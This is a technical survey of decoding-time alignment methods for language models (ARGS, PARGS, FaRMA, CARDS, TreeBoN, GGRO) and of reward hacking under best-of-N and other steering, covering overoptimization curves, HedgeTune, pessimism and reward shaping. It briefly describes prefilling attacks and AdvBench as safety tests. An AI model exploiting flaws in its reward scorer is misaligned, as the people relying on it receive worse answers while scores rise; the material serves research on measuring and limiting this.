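Mudgal and colleagues used their scorers for tokenwise control, which adjusts every token's probability, and blockwise control, which draws K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest prefix score and repeats from there. Blockwise control works like best-of-N applied to one block at a time, so the user sees text after one block instead of waiting for the whole response. The best-of-N upper bound on KL divergence applies to each block, so the bound for the whole response is that figure times the number of blocks.

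In their experiments, both the base model and the scorer were versions of PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. One test used response length as the reward, because a program can measure it exactly. Blockwise control with 6 candidates per block produced about the same length and divergence as best-of-50. In a second test, a larger PaLM 2 model judged helpfulness and harmlessness. Blockwise control improved the results substantially and tokenwise control only slightly, but neither matched best-of-N. Longer blocks did better, up to 32 tokens, the longest tested.

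The scorers' accuracy may explain this. On unseen pairs of finished responses, the prefix scorers picked the preferred one 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them. Two prefixes that differ by one token usually have nearly the same value, so a noisy scorer can't rank them reliably. The values differ more when the prefixes differ by a block of 32 tokens.

Blockwise control also combines well with training. When the base model was already trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues, 8 candidates per block worked about as well as 32 without DPO.

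### Reward models built to score tokens

Rashid and colleagues proposed PARGS as a remedy in 2024. It keeps Bradley–Terry training but applies it to prefixes. For each recorded pair of responses, PARGS cuts both after the same number of tokens and trains the reward model to score the preferred response's prefix above the other's. It repeats this for randomly selected lengths. Generation then works as in stochastic ARGS.

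The labels for the prefixes are an assumption, since people compared only finished responses. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefixes' scores reflects how often responses beginning with one prefix beat responses beginning with the other in the dataset. Rashid and colleagues later proved that these scores can be wrong. A prefix that begins the best possible response can still get a low score if most of the recorded responses that share it end badly.

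The 2024 tests graded the results with a separate reward model. Higher is better within a row, but the scales differ between rows.

| Task | Base model | ARGS | PARGS | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | GPT-2 large | 1.57 | 2.36 | 2.20 |
| Helpful and harmless dialogue | Llama-2-7B | −0.97 | −0.88 | 0.17 |
| General instructions (UltraFeedback) | Zephyr-7B | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.15 |

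PARGS clearly beat ARGS only on summaries. On the two more open-ended tasks, best-of-10 did far better than both, but it also used far more computation. On the dialogue task, best-of-10 added nine times the base model's computation, while PARGS added about half of the base model's computation because its reward model was some 20 times smaller than the base model.

*GenARM* (2024) builds the token scores into the reward model itself. It defines the reward of a response as its log-probability under a second language model, π_r:

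r(x,y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, y_<t).

Training on ordinary preference pairs adjusts π_r to give preferred responses higher sums, and each token's term then serves as its score. In the paper's example, which asks how to deal with people who disagree with you, the words "respect" and "kind" scored high in a harmless answer, while "ignore" and "cruel" scored low in a harmful one. During generation, the program multiplies each token's base probability by its probability under π_r, raised to the power 1/β, and rescales. One run of π_r scores the whole vocabulary, so candidates don't need separate calls. The rule uses only the current token's term and leaves out the average over completions, so it only approximates the tilted distribution. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) extend the design to several preferences at once.

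FaRMA, which Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2025, also scores every possible next token in one call, but it aims at the value of the best completion. Its training alternates between two steps:

1. On pairs of finished responses, the model learns to score the winner above the loser, as in ordinary Bradley–Terry training.
2. On prefixes taken from winning responses, it learns to make the prefix's score equal to the highest score among all its one-token extensions.

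If training satisfies the second condition everywhere, each prefix has the score of the best response that can follow it. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, no prefix scores higher than one that leads to the best response. Real training falls short of this, and because the maximum is taken over the whole vocabulary, one token with too high a score raises the score of the entire prefix.

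The comparison of the methods used Reddit summaries, with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the base model and a separate reward model as the judge. The rewards are averages over 100 prompts, reported with standard errors.

| Method | Average reward | Model calls per response | Minutes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling without steering | 0.98 ± 0.18 | not reported | 2 |
| Controlled Decoding, by token | 1.15 ± 0.16 | 663 | 29 |
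| ARGS | 1.46 ± 0.16 | 657 | 32 |
| PARGS | 1.56 ± 0.19 | 642 | 31 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 ± 0.15 | 107 | 5 |
| DPO (changes the base model's weights) | 2.08 ± 0.18 | not reported | 2 |

The speed advantage is clear and follows from the design, but the quality advantage is less certain. On a dialogue task with 50 prompts and the Pythia-2.8B model, FaRMA scored 1.80 and PARGS 1.63, with standard errors of about 0.18, so the difference could be due to chance. Both base models are very small, and it's unclear whether the ranking holds for larger ones.

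### Complete segments and tree search

Another approach keeps the ordinary reward model and asks it for a score only at suitable points. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, call their method CARDS and find those points through entropy:

H = −Σ_v π(v | x, prefix) · log π(v | x, prefix).

The entropy of the base model's next-token distribution is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are plausible. It tends to be low within a phrase and to rise at the start of a new one. CARDS therefore ends a segment just before any token at which the entropy passes a threshold, or after a maximum length such as 32 tokens.

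The reward model then scores the response up to the end of the segment. If the score r reaches a threshold t, the program keeps the segment. If not, it keeps the segment with probability exp((r − t)/β) and otherwise discards it and draws a new one. At β = 1, it keeps 37% of segments that score one point below the threshold. The threshold rises as the response grows, because longer prefixes tend to score higher.

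CARDS balances calls to the base model and the reward model. With LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF prompts, it made 873 model calls per response. Best-of-20 made 2,580, nearly all to the base model, and ARGS made 5,248, nearly all to the reward model. Generating 100 responses took 76 minutes with CARDS, 235 with best-of-20 and 239 with ARGS. GPT-4 rated CARDS responses 6.28 on average, compared with 5.80 for best-of-20 and 5.26 without steering. The safety gains were small. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, CARDS reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 93% with LLaMA-7B and from 71% to 63% with Mistral-7B.

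In the 2025 comparison by Rashid and colleagues, CARDS scored 1.92 on the dialogue task, slightly above FaRMA, but took four times as long. Its responses to the same prompt were also very similar. On a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, ten CARDS responses to one dialogue prompt averaged 0.86, compared with 0.29 for the unsteered model.

CARDS depends on ordinary reward models remaining accurate for prefixes that end at a complete segment. Li and colleagues found that the scores of such prefixes correlated strongly with those of the finished responses. Qiu and colleagues used the same kind of reward model and entropy rule but found almost no correlation when they cut responses at about a third of their length. Complete segments did only slightly better than arbitrary cuts.

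Neither result is conclusive. Qiu and colleagues looked at responses to a single prompt. Li and colleagues measured the correlation across a dataset of many prompts. Part of that correlation may come from some prompts receiving high scores whatever the response, which does not help a system choose between continuations of one prompt. A builder can check this by drawing a few dozen responses to each of several prompts, scoring them at the intended cutting points, and correlating those scores with the final ones separately for each prompt.

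TreeBoN, Qiu and colleagues' own method, replaces the scorer for fragments. It uses a model that has gone through DPO and a copy of the same model from before that training. The score of a prefix is

Σ_k (1/k) · log( π_DPO(y_k | x, y_<k) / π_before(y_k | x, y_<k) ).

A positive term means that preference training made the token more likely. Dividing by the position k gives early tokens the most weight. With the paper's usual settings, the procedure is as follows:

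1. The base model writes 128 openings, each a quarter of the maximum length.
2. The program scores them and keeps the best 32.
3. The base model writes four continuations of each, which makes 128 candidates again. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the responses reach full length.
4. An ordinary reward model picks the best of the 128 finished responses.

TreeBoN generates the same total number of tokens as best-of-128. In tests with Llama 3 8B models on four datasets, GPT-4 preferred TreeBoN's response to that of best-of-128 in 61% to 65% of cases when responses had at most 192 tokens. At 768 tokens, the rate fell to 55% to 58% with one DPO model and 47% to 52% with another, so the tree no longer helped with the second model.

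When an ordinary reward model scored the fragments in TreeBoN's tree, the method won only 51% to 53% of comparisons with best-of-N, which supports Qiu and colleagues' criticism of such scores. Using the DPO-based score to choose among whole responses, without a tree, won 52% to 60%. Part of TreeBoN's advantage therefore came from its different scoring model rather than from earlier selection. A builder who already has a suitable DPO model could also generate responses directly with it, which is the first alternative to test.

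### Intervening only where the base model is uncertain

Most tokens in a response are nearly determined by what precedes them, and steering them uses computation without changing much. Recent methods therefore intervene at a small share of positions. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) builds on a 2025 method by Fei and colleagues that inserts tokens from a small instruction-tuned model wherever a large untuned model's prediction is uncertain. The 2026 method, GGRO, gets its suggestions from the reward model instead and needs no second language model.

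GGRO lets the base model write normally until the entropy of the next token passes a threshold. It then computes the gradient of the reward with respect to the draft's tokens. This takes one backward pass through the reward model and estimates how the score would change if the token at that position were replaced with any other in the vocabulary. GGRO inserts the most promising token, called a nudging token, and the base model continues to the next uncertain point. GGRO repeats this a few times for the same segment and keeps the version with the highest reward.

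The inserted token can be one that the base model would almost never sample, whereas CARDS and TreeBoN, like best-of-N, can only use text that the base model samples.

Lin and Zhang tested the method with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model of the same size. Their safety test used a prefilling attack, in which the attacker supplies the first words of a compliant answer to a harmful request. They also measured how often the model refused harmless requests, how accurately it answered MMLU-Pro (a set of difficult multiple-choice questions), and how long it took to answer 100 of those questions.

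| Method | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 54.0% | 6.0% | 44.1% | not reported |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 4.0% | 51.4% | 1,455 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 52.5% | 1,293 |
| CARDS | 35.6% | 4.4% | 50.3% | 528 |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 3.6% | 54.0% | 367 |

GGRO beat best-of-64, the next best method, by 8.1 points on safety. It refused more often than best-of-64 but less often than the unsteered model. Its lead in accuracy is small, and rejection sampling of whole responses reached 53.2%. ARGS raised accuracy by seven points here, more than the theory about scoring fragments would suggest, so a strong modern reward model evidently provides some useful information about unfinished text.

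The gains depend on the models. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a weaker reward model, attacks succeeded 59.4% of the time against GGRO and 60.5% against CARDS, a difference within the variation between runs. In that setting, ARGS lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy from 39.5% to 37.3%.

Removing the gradient and drawing segments from the base model instead raised the attack success rate from 26% to 38%, so the choice of token matters as well as its position. Raising the entropy threshold from 1.5 to 2.0 nats reduced the share of nudging tokens in the text from 9.7% to 6.3% and also raised the success rate from 26% to 38%. Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 increased the share to 16.2% but reduced the success rate by only one point. The method is sometimes slower than the alternatives. On short dialogue responses, it took 252 minutes for 100 prompts, compared with 201 for best-of-64 and 92 for CARDS.

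### Access each method requires

| Method | Access to the base model | Scoring model at run time | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | probabilities of the top k tokens | reward model, k calls per token | none beyond an ordinary reward model |
| RAD, PARGS | probabilities of the top k tokens | reward model for prefixes, k calls per token | training on prefixes |
| Controlled Decoding, by token | next-token probabilities | prefix scorer | training with the base model's samples or probabilities |
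| Controlled Decoding, by block | continuation of a given prefix | prefix scorer, K calls per block | the same training |
| GenARM, FaRMA | next-token probabilities | token scorer, one call per token | training a scorer with the same vocabulary |
| CARDS | next-token probabilities, to compute entropy | reward model, one call per drawn segment | setting the entropy and reward thresholds |
| TreeBoN | continuation of a given prefix | DPO model, its earlier copy and a reward model | none if these models exist |
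| GGRO | next-token probabilities | reward model's weights, for gradients | setting the entropy threshold |

GenARM, FaRMA and GGRO require the reward model and the base model to share a vocabulary. GenARM and FaRMA return one number for each token in a fixed list, and the program can add these numbers to the base model's only if both models split text in the same way. GGRO needs the same match because its gradient refers to the reward model's own tokens. ARGS and CARDS can convert the candidate to plain text before scoring it, so their reward model can come from a different family. Blockwise control and TreeBoN work even with a commercial interface that returns no probabilities, as long as it can continue a given prefix.

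## Setting the strength of guidance and limiting reward hacking

Every steering method has a setting for its strength: the number of candidates N, the weight w on the score, or 1/β in the tilted distribution. Raising it usually raises the proxy reward, the score the system computes. The true reward, the quality the developers want, often rises at first and then falls.

### Why selection finds the scorer's mistakes

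Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The best-scoring of 16 responses then scores about 2.5 points above average, but its true quality is only about 1.25 points above average, because choosing the highest score tends to select a response with a large positive error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

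Independent errors like these reduce the benefit of selection, but they don't make quality fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that when such errors are bell-shaped, a higher score still means higher quality on average. Quality falls only when errors are concentrated among the highest scores. Suppose one base-model response in 1,000 is worthless but exploits a flaw in the scoring model and outscores every ordinary response. Best-of-16 returns such a response 1.6% of the time, best-of-256 23% of the time and best-of-1,000 63% of the time. Selection therefore improves quality when N is small, because it usually chooses among ordinary responses, but when N is large it usually returns an exploit.

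A preference for long answers is a common flaw of this kind. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length itself, and strong selection then favours answers far longer than any in that data. In other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, Gao and colleagues saw very long answers to prompts that called for short ones.

Token-level methods can also fail through over-steering, in which the text degenerates and even the proxy reward falls. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. The fall that Khanov and colleagues saw in ARGS at high w was over-steering, which shows up in the system's own scores, whereas hacking does not. When Wang and colleagues ran ARGS on Qwen3-8B and raised 1/β from 0.5 to 2, the average proxy reward rose, but the share of responses that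 GPT-4 rated at least as good as unsteered ones dropped below 40%.

### The curve for best-of-N

Measuring the rise and fall with human judges would take a very large number of comparisons, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a "gold-standard" reward model, the six-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then selected responses by proxy score and recorded the gold scores of those selected.

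For best-of-N, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL.

R is the gain over the base model, α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly errors reverse that improvement. This β is unrelated to the β of the tilted distribution. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data with N up to 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well.

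With illustrative coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.3, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β) ≈ 1.67, where R = α²/(4β) ≈ 0.83. The best-of-N formula for KL divergence converts d into a number of candidates.

| N | KL (nats) | d | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

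The curve is flat near its peak. Sixteen candidates achieve 96% of the maximum gain for little more than a third of the computation.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their curves peaked higher. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger base model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

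Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, R = d(α − β log d), and used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same change in reward. A safe divergence for one method therefore does not show what is safe for another. Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning runs worked like stopping them early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

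The gold and proxy models were all versions of GPT-3, and the gold model's labels were correct by definition. The experiment therefore leaves out human labellers' mistakes, and its coefficients don't carry over to other systems. The shape of its curves is more general, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for length in training changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not stop the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

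### A definition and a theorem

Khalaf and colleagues define reward hacking for any method with a strength parameter θ, where increasing θ raises both the expected proxy reward and the KL divergence. Hacking occurs if there is a value θ† such that every θ > θ† gives a lower expected true reward than θ†. They call the best stopping point the hacking threshold and define it as the largest such θ†. But every point beyond the peak in true reward also meets the condition, so it should be defined as the smallest.

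The analysis of best-of-N replaces each proxy score with its rank u, the share of base-model responses that score lower, so the winner's rank has density N·uᴺ⁻¹. Let r(u) be the true reward of responses at rank u. The main theorem states that, for any bounded r, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. Which of four shapes this curve takes is supposed to depend on the slope of r at the lowest and highest ranks.

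| True reward among the lowest scores | True reward among the highest scores | Effect of stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| rises with the score | rises | steady improvement |
| rises | falls | improvement, then decline (hacking) |
| falls | rises | decline, then improvement |
| falls | falls | immediate decline |

The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose responses are good if they rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and worthless otherwise. The chance that best-of-N returns a good one is 0.9ᴺ − 0.5ᴺ + 1 − 0.999ᴺ. It rises from 0.40 at N = 1 to 0.61 at N = 3, falls to 0.05 at N = 50 and climbs to 0.99 at N = 5,000, so it changes direction twice. The curve has at most one peak if the true reward rises up to some rank and falls beyond it, as in Gao and colleagues' length example.

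Despite this objection, hacking is still inevitable if true quality falls as the score rises at the very top of the ranking. As N grows, nearly all winners come from there, so a large enough N must lower the true reward, however accurate the scoring model is elsewhere.

### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Soft best-of-N has two settings, N and β. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson as an alternative with only one, μ. For each request, the program draws a number n′ from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, samples n′ + 1 responses and returns the one with the highest score. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as ranks are, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above that of the tilted distribution with the same average reward.

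With μ = 3, the method uses four samples on average, and the winner's average rank is 0.77. Ordinary best-of-4 reaches 0.80 but moves further from the base model, by 0.64 nats compared with 0.49. The random sample size has a drawback for safety because, at μ = 3, the program draws only one response for 5% of requests and returns it without selection.

HedgeTune, from the same paper, finds the strength at which the true reward peaks. It works for best-of-N, soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson:

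1. Collect a set of base-model responses, each with a proxy score and a true-reward score.
2. Replace the proxy scores with ranks u between 0 and 1.
3. For a given strength θ, compute how likely the method is to return a response of each rank, and how that likelihood changes as θ rises.
4. Combine these with the true-reward scores to estimate the slope of the expected true reward. For best-of-N the slope is ∫ r(u)·(1 + N ln u)·uᴺ⁻¹ du.
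5. Search for the θ at which the slope is zero, and for best-of-N round it to a whole number.

For soft best-of-N with N fixed, the slope of the true reward against guidance strength is zero when the proxy rank and the true reward are uncorrelated among the returned responses. At that point, slightly stronger guidance no longer improves quality. Since the true reward can change direction more than once as guidance gets stronger, a zero slope may also mark a minor peak or even a low point, so it helps to plot the whole curve before choosing a strength.

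The true-reward scores take the most resources to obtain. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language model acting as a judge or from a reward model too slow for everyday use. The method needs these scores only once, for calibration, and doesn't require access to the base model's probabilities.

In the more realistic of two experiments, the researchers used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model as the base and an established reward model, AlpacaRM, as the true reward. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. When reward hacking occurred, HedgeTune found the guidance strength that gave the highest true reward. In some runs, any steering towards the proxy lowered the true reward, so the best setting was no steering. The proxies scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, about ten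 million in total, so the experiment doesn't show how well HedgeTune works with the few thousand judgements that most builders can collect.

### Coverage and pessimism

Tuning N has a limit, because an N large enough to find rare good responses also finds rare errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this trade-off through coverage, which measures how readily the base model produces the responses one would like to return. If π* is a better distribution that the system should match and π is the base model, the coverage coefficient is

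C = E_{y∼π*}[ π*(y|x) / π(y|x) ].

A high coefficient C means poor coverage. If π* always returns one particular response, C is 1 divided by that response's base probability, so it is 10 for a probability of 0.1 and 10,000 for a probability of 0.0001.

Let ε² be the mean squared difference between proxy and true reward over the base model's responses. Huang and colleagues prove that every selection method falls short of π* by at least ¼·√(C·ε²) on some problems. With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.25 points. More computation can't remove this shortfall, but a more accurate reward model or a base model that produces good responses more often can reduce it.

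For best-of-N, the shortfall is at most C/N + √(N·ε²), up to constants and logarithms. As N grows, the first term shrinks because the samples are more likely to include a good response, and the second grows because they are also more likely to include one that the reward model scores wrongly. In the example with one worthless exploit in 1,000 responses, an error of one point on each exploit gives ε² = 0.001, so the second term reaches one point at N = 1,000. Even with the best choice of N, this bound shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3) as the reward model improves, whereas the optimal rate is proportional to ε.

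Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, is deliberately cautious about high scores on rare responses. It replaces the KL penalty with a χ² penalty, which grows much faster when a response becomes many times more likely than under the base model. Instead of multiplying base probabilities by exp(r/β), the target distribution multiplies them by max(0, (r − λ)/β), where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The procedure has four steps:

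1. Draw N responses and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the average multiplier over these responses is 1.
3. Go through a set of N responses, accepting each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and return the first one accepted.
4. If none is accepted, return one further draw.

Suppose the exploit scores 1, every other response scores 0 and β = 0.1. The exponential rule multiplies the exploit's probability by about 22,000 before rescaling, and the system returns it 96% of the time. The pessimistic rule, which is linear, multiplies it by 11, so the system returns it 1.1% of the time. β weights a different penalty in each rule, so its values are not strictly comparable, but the pessimistic rule limits how far one extreme score can move the output. It limits rare excellent responses just as much, because the system can't distinguish them from exploits by score alone.

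With β fixed, the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N and doesn't weaken as N grows, so N depends only on the computing budget. Performance can still drop if it started above the guaranteed level. The best β depends on C and ε, which a builder doesn't know, so the builder has to tune β.

Huang and colleagues compared the pessimistic method with best-of-8,192, using Phi-3-Mini as the base model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, with best-of-N first and the pessimistic method second. The MMLU results cover only mathematics and chemistry.

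| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 / 0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 4.1 / 5.6 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.1 / 12.0 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
| ArMo-RM (7B) | 13.1 / 12.4 | 16.2 / 21.1 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

Pessimism prevented most of the damage from the weakest reward model and made little difference with Llama-RM. Many of the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison favours the new method because it used its best β, while best-of-N used a fixed, very large N. A well-chosen smaller N might have closed much of the gap.

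### Reward shaping as a Stackelberg game

Wang and colleagues change the reward and keep the decoding method the same. They treat alignment as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower then chooses the best response. The leader is the reward model's supplier, who knows the user's utility and provides a reward between 0 and a bound B. The follower is the language model, whose response is the tilted distribution for that reward.

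In their example, a base model gives a politically slanted answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1, and the user values these at 1 and 2. With β = 1, using the true values as rewards gives the neutral answer a probability of 0.23. Using 0 and 3 instead raises it to 0.69. With only two answers, this has the same effect as keeping the true values and lowering β to 1/3.

With more answers, the optimal reward is B for every response the user values above a threshold m, and 0 for every response below it. The threshold equals the average utility that the steered model achieves under this reward. It differs between prompts, and the program estimates it from a few base-model samples. Because a small difference in score can switch the reward between 0 and B, the practical version uses a smooth step, B·σ(a·(r − m)), where a sets the steepness.

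The threshold is optimal for a given bound on the reward, but not necessarily for a given divergence. In the running example with rewards 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, replacing the rewards with 0, 0 and 2 raises average utility from 1.06 to 1.09 but increases the KL divergence from 0.30 to 0.41 nats. The original rewards with β ≈ 0.86 reach an average utility of 1.17 at that same divergence. The theory also assumes that the learned reward is the user's real utility, so only the bound B protects against hacking. The practical argument for shaping is that it adapts to each prompt's scores and caps extreme ones.

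The experiments applied shaping to ARGS and Controlled Decoding, mostly with Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4 rated shaped responses at least as good as unshaped ones in 66.8% of comparisons on average. Wang and colleagues also steered with one reward model and graded with another:

| Method | Steering model | Grading model | Unshaped | Shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Qwen | 3.20 | 3.40 |
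| Controlled Decoding | UltraRM-13B | Skywork-Llama | −0.97 | −0.66 |
| ARGS | Skywork-Qwen | UltraRM-13B | −4.58 | −4.52 |

The gain remained each time but was close to zero in the last row. UltraRM-13B and Skywork-Qwen ranked 40% of response pairs differently and scored the same response highest out of ten for only 20% of prompts. UltraRM-13B and Skywork-Llama ranked 31% of pairs differently and scored the same response highest for 36% of prompts.

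A simpler protection is to cap the reward. Limiting each ARGS token reward to 2 prevented hacking at all the guidance strengths tested. However, a cap erases the reward differences between good responses. In one setting, capping lowered Controlled Decoding's average reward from 3.10 to 2.96, while shaping raised it to 3.37.

### When selection can be learned at all

The guarantees above assume that a reward model with a known error is already available. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask when a learner can use labelled examples alone to learn to select good responses. In their setting, each response is either good or bad, the true reward belongs to a known class of reward functions, and the base model writes a good response with probability at least γ for almost every prompt. The learner sees labelled sets of k responses,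 then has to pick a good response from a new set.

They prove that this is possible for a class of reward functions if and only if its alignment dimension is finite. The dimension is the largest number d of response pairs, each attached to a prompt, such that for each of the 2ᵈ ways to label one response in every pair good and the other bad, some reward function in the class agrees. If d has no limit, labels for some pairs may give no information about the next one.

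When the dimension is finite, a tournament works. The learner trains a model to pick the good response from a pair with one good and one bad response, compares every pair of candidates, and returns the candidate with the most wins. If the model judges every good-bad pair correctly, each good response beats all the bad ones and so has more wins than any of them. For γ = 0.1 and an error rate of 5%, the proof requires 37 candidates and therefore 666 comparisons per request.

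Hanneke and colleagues also construct cases where selection is learnable but familiar strategies fail. In one, the strategy is to learn a good-or-bad reward function from the training data and then optimise it. This fails because the right choice depends on which candidates are present. In another, a pessimistic rule fails because it accepts only responses that every remaining reward function labels good, and there are none.

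The theory assumes noiseless labels and several labelled responses per prompt. It leaves open whether learning real-valued scores and then optimising them would succeed, so it doesn't rule out ordinary reward models. Builders also can't use it to choose N, because nobody has a practical way to compute the alignment dimension of a neural reward model.

### A tuning procedure

A builder can set the strength by measurement, without knowing ε, C or the shape of the true reward:

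1. Choose a few hundred prompts that resemble real use, and set some aside for a final check.
2. For best-of-N, draw M responses to each prompt, with M larger than any N under consideration, and score them all with both the reward model and an independent judge. With 300 prompts and M = 64, this takes 19,200 judgements.
3. Compute the judge's average score for every N from this one set. If the M responses are sorted from lowest to highest proxy score, the i-th one wins a random draw of N with probability C(i−1, N−1)/C(M, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For token-level methods, generate fresh responses at each value of w or 1/β.
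4. Plot the proxy reward, the judge's score, response length and a measure of repetition against the strength, with error bars. Add the KL divergence if the base model's probabilities are available. Make separate plots for the main types of prompt, since an average can hide hacking in one of them.
5. Choose the weakest setting whose judge score is within the margin of error of the best. Confirm it on the prompts set aside, and repeat the procedure after any change of base model, reward model or typical use.

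In these plots, the warning sign of reward hacking is a proxy reward that keeps rising while the judge's score levels off or falls. If both fall, over-steering is the more likely cause.

The judge should not be the steering model or a model trained on the same preferences, because shared errors would make both curves rise together. A second reward model takes little compute, but a disagreement may only mean that the two models reward different qualities, as with UltraRM-13B and Skywork-Qwen. A strong general language model can compare steered with unsteered responses in random order, with ties reported separately. People should also grade a sample, since a language model may favor long or confident answers just as the reward model does.

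Some signs of reward hacking are visible in the text. Answers grow longer without adding information, phrases repeat, and responses to different prompts start to resemble one another. Wang and colleagues track repeated word sequences and the similarity in meaning between prompt and response, which both take little compute. Neither measure detects a fluent, relevant answer that is wrong. The builder can look for such answers by reading the responses whose proxy rank is furthest above their judge rank, starting with the highest proxy scores, because stronger selection will return these more often.

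## Combining several scoring criteria

Most systems have more than one criterion. For example, an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A reward model trained on overall preference fixes the balance between these qualities during training. With a separate scoring model for each criterion, a deployer can change the balance later, but the system then needs a rule for choosing between candidates that each have several scores. The system can add the scores, mix the predictions of several language models, compare candidates in pairs, or maximise one score while keeping another within a limit.

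### Weighted sums and the spread of scores

The usual rule gives each criterion k a weight w_k and adds the weighted scores:

S(y) = w₁·r₁(x,y) + w₂·r₂(x,y) + …

The weighted sum S = Σ_k w_k·r_k can replace the reward in best-of-N or in any method that scores unfinished text. In the reward-tilted distribution, each criterion then multiplies the base probability by its own factor, exp(w_k·r_k/β).

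A criterion's influence is its weight times the standard deviation of its scores among the candidates, so the weights alone don't show how much each criterion counts. Separately trained reward models have different scales. Bradley–Terry training tends to space scores more widely for criteria on which labellers agree than for those on which they often disagree, regardless of how important the criteria are. Adding a constant to all of one criterion's scores doesn't change the ranking, but widening their spread gives that criterion more influence.

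In *Swiss-Knife*, Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) measured these spreads for three scoring models. The median standard deviation within a set of candidates was 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. They calculate that equal weights give harmlessness about 52% of the influence, helpfulness 39% and honesty 9%. (The rounded medians give 54%, 38% and 9%.) If the three scores are uncorrelated, honesty accounts for only about 2% of the variance in the total, because variance depends on the squares of these shares. To equalise the influence by hand, a deployer would have to set weights of about 12% for harmlessness, 16% for helpfulness and 72% for honesty.

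Even when scores are correctly scaled, a weighted sum can fail to select a balanced candidate whatever the weights. Suppose three candidates have helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If the weights sum to one, the third candidate always totals 4 and one of the others always totals at least 5, so the third never wins. A rule that selects the most helpful candidate with a harmlessness score of at least 3 would pick it.

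### Mixing separately aligned models

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combine criteria without a scoring model at run time. Their method, multi-objective decoding or MOD, needs one trained language model per criterion. At each step, the program raises each model's next-token probabilities to the power of that model's weight, multiplies them together and picks the token with the highest product:

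π₁(v)^w₁ · π₂(v)^w₂ · …, where the weights sum to one.

Suppose a model trained for helpfulness gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a model trained for harmlessness gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With equal weights, the geometric means are 0.24, 0.30 and 0.24, so MOD picks the second token, which is fairly likely under both models. Averaging the probabilities would give 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, which would rank that token last.

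The rule follows from the tilted distribution. A model trained perfectly for reward r_k has the distribution π·exp(r_k/β), up to rescaling. Raising each such distribution to the power w_k and multiplying gives

π · exp( (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …)/β ),

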